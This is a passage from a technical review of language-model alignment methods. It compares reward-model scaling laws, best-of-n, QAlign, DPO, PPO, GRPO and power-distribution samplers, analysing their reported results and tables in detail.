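The theory explains why the true reward levels off but not why it declines, because the proof uses an ideal proxy, the expected true reward given the data, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers the true reward on average. The assumption of independent rewards is also far from practice, because a reward model is useful only if it generalises to responses that nobody has compared. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of this generalisation. The law's relevance to real reward models therefore depends on the experiments.

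Aouad and colleagues took their gold scores from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter model, and used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. Those responses formed 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. The researchers varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. They therefore didn't test the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

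They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using order statistics for best-of-n and importance weights for the tilt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward across the tested settings and fitted these peaks with a + b·√(log M). The table shows R², the share of the variation in the peaks that the fit explains.

| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilt |
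|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | No noise | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | No noise | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | No noise | 0.972 | 0.970 |

For the noisy labels, each preference was drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The range of 97% to 99% in the abstract covers only the labels without noise.

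The experiments clearly rule out growth as fast as √M or M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a fit with √M has an R² of 0.803 and a fit with M has an R² of 0.571. The experiments separate √(log M) from log M much less well, because log M only doubles over the range tested, from 6.4 to 12.6, and a straight line in log M reproduces √(log M) over that range with an R² of about 0.998. For the same smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a fit with log M has an R² of 0.990, and with noisy labels log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) does. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) has a statistically significant advantage.

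The law held even though the gold rewards were not exactly normally distributed. Their distribution had a longer tail towards low scores on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. But the fits only cover the height of the peak, not the KL divergence where it occurs, so they don't test the recommendation to let K grow with log(pM). The largest n tested corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, so the method would miss any peak beyond that.

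Best-of-n and tilting gave almost the same quality of fit in every setting. This is limited evidence of robustness, because both methods reweight the same 8,192 responses by the same proxy scores, and under a strong tilt the pool no longer represents π_β. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained models to future work. Such tests are needed because trained models followed a different curve from best-of-n in the PPO experiments of Gao and colleagues.

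## Experiments that set samplers against best-of-n and trained models

Faria and Smith tested QAlign, their Markov chain that rewrites the end of a response, against best-of-n, two kinds of voting and a model trained with DPO. Other researchers have used samplers, best-of-n and training to target the power distribution, which needs no reward model.

### QAlign with two reward models

For the first experiment, Faria and Smith trained a reward model for grade-school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, generated 64 pairs of solutions to each training problem, and they used the known answers to choose which pairs to train on. QAlign then sampled from the same Llama model with β = 1. They compared it with best-of-n and two kinds of vote, all three of which used independently drawn solutions. Each method had 4,096 solutions per problem. A plain vote returns the most common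 final answer and ignores the reward. A weighted vote gives each solution the weight exp(r/β) and returns the answer with the largest total.

On GSM8K, QAlign's error rate kept falling as the budget grew, while the plain vote soon stopped improving. Best-of-n was ahead of QAlign for a while, then got worse. The weighted vote did well at first but fell behind at larger budgets.

The second test set was GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant clauses. The reward model was less reliable there, which hurt best-of-n and the weighted vote more than the plain vote. QAlign matched the plain vote once it had enough compute. The paper's introduction lists the plain vote among the methods QAlign beat in this experiment, but the GSM-Symbolic result doesn't support that. The abstract on the NeurIPS 2025 page mentions only the second experiment.

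That experiment used the Tülu 3 family, whose developers released the models, code and training data. The base model was Tülu3-8B-SFT, and the reward model was trained on the same preference data as Tülu3-8B-DPO, the trained model in the comparison. Faria and Smith set β = 0.5 and used 1,024 samples per prompt. Prompts in IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, have no single correct answer to vote for, so the voting methods returned the response whose wording overlapped most with the others on average.

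| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU-Redux | TruthfulQA | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAlign | 87.8 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 51.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO model, plain vote | 87.9 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 45.4 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| Plain vote | 86.3 | 49.4 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Weighted vote | 85.2 | 53.0 | 62.2 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Best-of-n | 74.3 | 31.6 | 57.1 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 53.5 |

QAlign had the best score on every benchmark among the methods that used the base model. It was closer to a tie with the DPO model, which was slightly ahead on GSM8K, MMLU-Redux and IFEval. Most of QAlign's lead over the DPO model in the average comes from TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions. Without it, the averages are 70.9 for QAlign and 70.7 for the DPO model. QAlign's 2.2-point lead on MATH500 is about as large as the standard error of a single score on 500 problems.

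The paper's plots of accuracy against compute leave out the training of the DPO model, which took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. An 8-billion-parameter model uses roughly 16 billion operations per token. If responses have 500 tokens, 1,024 steps of QAlign use about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per prompt, not counting the reward model. Training therefore took as much compute as running QAlign on about 4,300 prompts.

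### The effect of voting

QAlign picks its final answer by a vote over the samples in the chain, while best-of-n returns one response. The gap between them combines the effects of sampling and voting, and the effect of voting can be large. For example, if a distribution gives the right answer 45% of the time and two wrong answers 30% and 25% of the time, a vote over 1,000 independent samples is almost always right.

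In the Tülu experiment, the plain vote beat best-of-n by 8.8 points on average without using the reward model or the chain. That is about two-thirds of QAlign's 13.6-point lead over best-of-n. Faria and Smith don't report the accuracy of a single response from the end of QAlign's chain, which would show how much sampling contributes. They also don't report the result of dividing the 1,024 drafts into 64 groups of 16 and holding a vote among the best drafts from each group, which would be another useful comparison.

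The weighted vote is a fairer control because it has the same target as QAlign. As computation grows, both methods converge to the answer that a vote over exact samples from π_β would give. The weighted vote's low average comes entirely from IFEval. Without IFEval, the weighted vote averages 61.6, the plain vote 59.7 and QAlign 65.0. The weighted vote reduces to the plain vote when the weights are equal and to best-of-n when one weight dominates, yet on IFEval it scored about ten points below the worse of those two methods. The paper doesn't explain why.

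QAlign still leads the weighted vote by 5.0 points on MATH500, 5.4 on TruthfulQA, 2.6 on GSM8K and 0.3 on MMLU-Redux. Since both methods target π_β, large differences suggest that at least one is far from it, but higher benchmark accuracy doesn't show which is closer. The weighted vote could be inaccurate if the tilt is strong. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, 1,024 drafts are equivalent to about 377 exact samples at β = σ but only 19 at β = σ/2. With a weak tilt, the weighted vote should be accurate, and QAlign's lead would need another explanation, such as a chain that hasn't converged or a vote that leaves out rejected steps.

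### Unequal pressure on the reward

Faria and Smith chose β by acceptance rate and didn't match the methods by KL divergence from the base model. That divergence can be as high as 5.9 for best-of-1,024. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the tilted distribution has a divergence of 0.5 at β = σ, about the same as best-of-3 or best-of-4, and 2 at β = σ/2, about the same as best-of-19. QAlign's target distribution was therefore probably much closer to the base model than the distribution that best-of-n reached in the table.

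Best-of-n also had too many drafts at n = 1,024. Faria and Smith found that its score peaked at a smaller budget than in the first experiment. They conclude that best-of-n is not effective for real-world alignment problems, but the experiment supports a narrower claim, that best-of-n does badly when nobody tunes n. Sriraman and Block's proof that best-of-n is close to optimal on win rate assumes a tuned n. Even with 1,024 drafts, best-of-n averaged 53.5%, compared with about 43% for a single response, a figure implied by QAlign's reported improvement of 57% over a single response.

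QAlign improves steadily with compute, as one would expect from a chain approaching a mild, fixed target. This doesn't show that the tilted distribution is safe at other tilt strengths, because each reward model was tested at only one β. Plotting accuracy against β would show whether the chosen target lies before or after the peak.

The experiment also has no policy-gradient baseline. DPO trains on recorded comparisons and doesn't use the reward model to score new responses, so the experiment can't show how a chain compares with PPO or GRPO when all three use the same learned reward.

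### PPO and GRPO against the best possible trade-off

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, come closer to that comparison. Without running a Markov chain, they estimated the reward that the exact tilted distribution would achieve at each KL divergence and measured how close best-of-n, PPO and GRPO came to it.

Their estimate starts from the definition of π_β, which gives log[π_β(y)/π₀(y)] = r(y)/β − log Z. Averaging this under π_β, averaging it again under π₀, and subtracting removes log Z:

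E_π_β[r] − E_π₀[r] = β · [KL(π_β‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π_β)]

In the running example, where the base model produces a response type of weight 1,000 with probability 0.001, the two divergences are 2.76 and 0.69. Their sum is 3.45, which is the gain in expected reward in units of β. The same gain is also a covariance under the base model:

E_π_β[r] − E_π₀[r] = Cov_π₀(r, exp(r/β)/Z)

The covariance needs only base-model drafts and their rewards, so a developer can estimate the best possible gain before training anything.

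When rewards are normally distributed, the gain in reward does grow with the square root of KL. Both divergences equal σ²/(2β²), so the identity from Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives a gain of σ²/β, which is exactly σ√(2·KL). They therefore overstate their result when they write that it disproves the square-root relationship, though their identity also covers other reward distributions.

They tested Pythia-1B, a small open model, on summarising Reddit posts, and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on answering safely when prompts invited harmful replies. They estimated the limit from 10,000 drafts per prompt and varied n from 1 to 10,000. For PPO and GRPO, they searched widely over training settings and plotted checkpoints from the best run.

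Best-of-n lay on or near the estimated limit at every KL divergence. PPO and GRPO lay well below it and achieved only a fraction of best-of-n's gain at the same KL. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for PPO in 2022.

When the KL divergence is large, best-of-n matches the estimated limit partly because of how the limit is estimated. At very small β, an estimate from any finite pool is the reward of the pool's best draft, which here is best-of-10,000. If rewards follow a bell curve, the pool is equivalent to about 25 exact samples at a divergence of 3 and about 3 at a divergence of 4. At larger divergences, the true limit could be higher than the plotted one. Best-of-n would then be further below the limit than it appears, and the shortfall already visible for PPO and GRPO would be larger.

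All the scores come from the reward model that the methods optimised. A method near the limit gets more of that reward for each unit of KL, but the scores don't show whether people would prefer its responses. They also don't show which part of training causes the gap. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that current reinforcement learning has a structural limitation, but changes that don't affect the reward can also increase KL.

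### The power distribution as a shared target

The power distribution with exponent α allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have tried to sample from it with a Markov chain, particle methods, best-of-n and a trained model.

Karan and Du proposed the chain, which runs ten rewriting steps after adding each block of 192 tokens. They build the response in blocks because a chain starting from a complete low-probability response could take a very long time to improve it. The base model writes all new text at temperature 1/α, and the target at each stage is the probability of the text so far, raised to the power α.

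For a response of T tokens, this generates about 10·T/(4 × 192) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Responses on MATH500 average 679 tokens, which gives a factor of 8.84.

The table compares the chain at α = 4 with models trained with GRPO on the MATH training problems. Scores are percentages. AlpacaEval 2.0 covers general requests. Its score is how often a language model judge prefers the response over GPT-4-turbo's, corrected for length.

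| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| | Chain | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| | Chain | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
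| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| | Chain | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

With the two Qwen models, the chain came within four points of GRPO on mathematics, the subject GRPO was trained on, and beat it on programming by 3.6 and 6.1 points. The programming benchmark, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, so the standard error of each score is nearly 4 points. The largest reported advantage over GRPO, 59.8 points, is for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval. That GRPO run was a weak baseline, since it hardly improved the model's mathematics score and lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

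On MATH500, low-temperature sampling achieves between 62% and 77% of the chain's gain over ordinary sampling, with no extra compute. The chain scores between 3 and 8 points higher than low-temperature sampling.

### Signs that the samplers miss the target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the samplers work as searches for high-probability text and never get close to the power distribution, so these gains don't come from sampling it.

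They ran the chain for 400 steps at several values of α. As α rose, the chain settled in a high-probability region and stopped exploring. They attribute this to the acceptance rule, which multiplies a ratio of target probabilities by a ratio of proposal probabilities. They report that the target ratio dominates at high α, so the chain accepts almost any text with a higher probability than the current one and behaves like a greedy search.

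How far this applies depends on how the chain makes its proposals. Let N_t be the sum, over all possible next tokens at position t, of the base model's probabilities raised to the power α. At temperature 1/α, the setting that Karan and Du chose for reasoning tasks, a proposed token has probability π₀^α/N_t. The factors π₀^α then cancel between the two ratios. For texts of equal length, the chain accepts with probability

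min{1, (product of N_t over the new ending) / (product of N_t over the old ending)}

The target ratio can't dominate here, because the proposal ratio cancels most of it. The account by Talwar and colleagues is a better fit for proposals at a fixed temperature. But the chain can still get stuck. N_t is 1 where the model is certain of the next token, and 2 × (½)⁴ = 1/8 where two tokens are equally likely and α = 4. The chain therefore accepts an ending with three more such two-way choices than the current one only once in 512 attempts on average, even if the two endings are equally good.

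A chain that stops moving may still be correct, because the power distribution becomes more concentrated as α grows and a correct chain should then move less. Starting chains from very different responses would help show whether the chain has failed or the distribution is concentrated.

The evidence is stronger for Power-SMC, which applies sequential Monte Carlo to the power distribution. With proposals at temperature 1/α, each new token multiplies a particle's weight by N_t, so a few uncertain tokens can make one particle's weight thousands of times smaller than another's. Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 particles and α = 4. Within 64 tokens of each resampling, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8. By the end, the particles had only six distinct beginnings among them. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) proposes a power sampler meant to preserve diversity.

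Talwar and colleagues make a similar argument about the rollouts that Ji and colleagues use to estimate the look-ahead factor. The estimate averages each completion's probability raised to the power α−1. If two completions have log-probabilities of −100 and −110 and α = 4, the first counts e³⁰ (about 10¹³) times as much as the second, so the average depends almost entirely on the most probable completion.

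To test whether correct weighting matters, they replaced it with a simple rule. The procedure generates sixteen low-temperature responses in parallel. After every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable and copies them to get back to sixteen. It doesn't try to sample from any target distribution.

### A model trained towards the power distribution

Talwar and colleagues also trained models towards the power distribution, with a policy-gradient method they call Power-RLOO. It minimises the average of

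log π_θ(y) − α·log π₀(y)

over the model's own responses. This average equals KL(π_θ‖π_α) − log Z_α, where π_α is the power distribution and Z_α its normaliser. The trained model samples at temperature 1/α throughout, so the new weights have to learn only the look-ahead factor. Training raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4, with 200 updates at each stage.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at α = 4. Best-of-n used 16 low-temperature drafts and selected one by average log-probability per token or total log-probability.

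| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: MATH500 | GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: MATH500 | GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini: MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-n, average | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-n, total | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
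| Best-of-n with copying | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | – | – | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, the rule that copies the most probable partial responses achieved between 80% and 100% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling, so proportional weighting added little. Ordinary best-of-n achieved about half the gain with two of the models, so choosing among partial responses seemed to help. On GPQA, the copying rule did worse than low-temperature sampling with all three models, and Power-SMC barely improved on low-temperature sampling.

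The table doesn't include Karan and Du's chain, so it doesn't show directly that simple selection can replace it.

Power-RLOO had the highest scores with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it trailed Power-SMC by three points on MATH500 with Phi-3.5-mini. According to the paper's text, best-of-n by average log-probability beat Power-RLOO on GPQA, but in the table Power-RLOO scored higher for both models with a reported result. Its 4.5-point lead over best-of-n on GPQA is weak evidence, because the benchmark has only 198 questions and the experiments used a single random seed and capped responses at 1,564 tokens.

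How closely Power-RLOO matches the power distribution is also uncertain, because the remaining divergence can't be calculated without log Z_α, which is unknown. Talwar and colleagues show that as α rose, the trained model's responses became more probable under the base model, while the probabilities of Power-SMC's responses stayed within a narrow range. This comparison favours the trained model, because its responses were drawn independently, whereas particles from one Power-SMC run share their beginnings.

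With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed to very short responses, which explains the missing results. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the target, since every extra token lowers a response's total probability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the base model stops immediately once in a million times and otherwise writes one of e⁶⁰ equally likely solutions. With α = 4, the empty response has weight (10⁻⁶)⁴ = 10⁻²⁴. The solutions together have weight e⁶⁰ × e⁻²⁴⁰ = e⁻¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁸, so an exact sampler would practically always return the empty response.

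If this is what happened, the samplers gave useful answers because they didn't converge. Some of Karan and Du's results fit that explanation. Responses from their chain were longer on average than ordinary ones (679 tokens against 600), although the target favours short ones. Accuracy changed little for α of 2 or more. They read this as robustness, but it could also mean that the chain isn't following the target.

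Karan and Du's chain at α = 4 had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1, and it matched the base model at large k. Power-RLOO's pass@k fell as α rose, as expected from a more concentrated target, although mild sharpening at α = 1.5 raised it above the base model's at large k. The two experiments used different models, so we can't tell from them whether the chain kept its diversity because it stopped short of the target.

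### Voting with sharpened probabilities

Sharpening the distribution can also make a vote less accurate. Suppose three solutions lead to the correct answer, each with probability 0.2, and one solution with probability 0.3 leads to a wrong answer. The remaining 0.1 is spread over many rare responses. A vote over base-model samples picks the correct answer, which has 60% of the probability. With α = 4, the correct solutions have a total weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 and the wrong one has 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so the vote picks the wrong answer.

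Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, looked for this effect using eight base-model responses per problem. They compared a plain vote with one that weighted each response by its probability raised to the power α−1, where α = 4. The benchmarks covered programming (BigCodeBench), competition mathematics (LiveAoPSBench) and university physics (PHYSICS). BigCodeBench programs have no short answer to count, so for that benchmark the study replaced the vote with a measure of similarity between responses.

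| Benchmark | Model | One response | Plain vote | Power-weighted vote | Rank-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench | Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
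| PHYSICS | Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| | Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weighting lowered the score in seven of the nine settings. In a representative setting, it raised the average probability of a correct answer from 0.433 to 0.464. But the average margin between the correct answer and the most probable wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072, because the wrong answer's probability rose even more.

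These results are weaker evidence about exact power samples than they may seem. Responses could run to 16,384 tokens, and the total log-probabilities of long responses can easily differ by 10 or more. At α = 4, a difference of 10 multiplies the relative weight by about 10¹³, so one response usually determines the vote. In practice, the power-weighted vote is close to best-of-8 selected by total probability, which favours short responses.

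Yang, Sun and Ma compared a weighted vote with a vote over repeated runs of Power-SMC, and the two gave the same answer on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. The weighted vote in that check used particles from a Power-SMC run, but the main experiment used base-model responses, so the check doesn't validate the main experiment's weights.

Their remedy ranks the eight responses by probability and weights each response by its rank, with the weight capped at the 75th percentile. A given rank therefore has the same influence however much the probabilities differ. This rank-weighted vote beat the plain vote in five settings and tied in one, with gains of at most 1.5 points and losses of at most 1.0.
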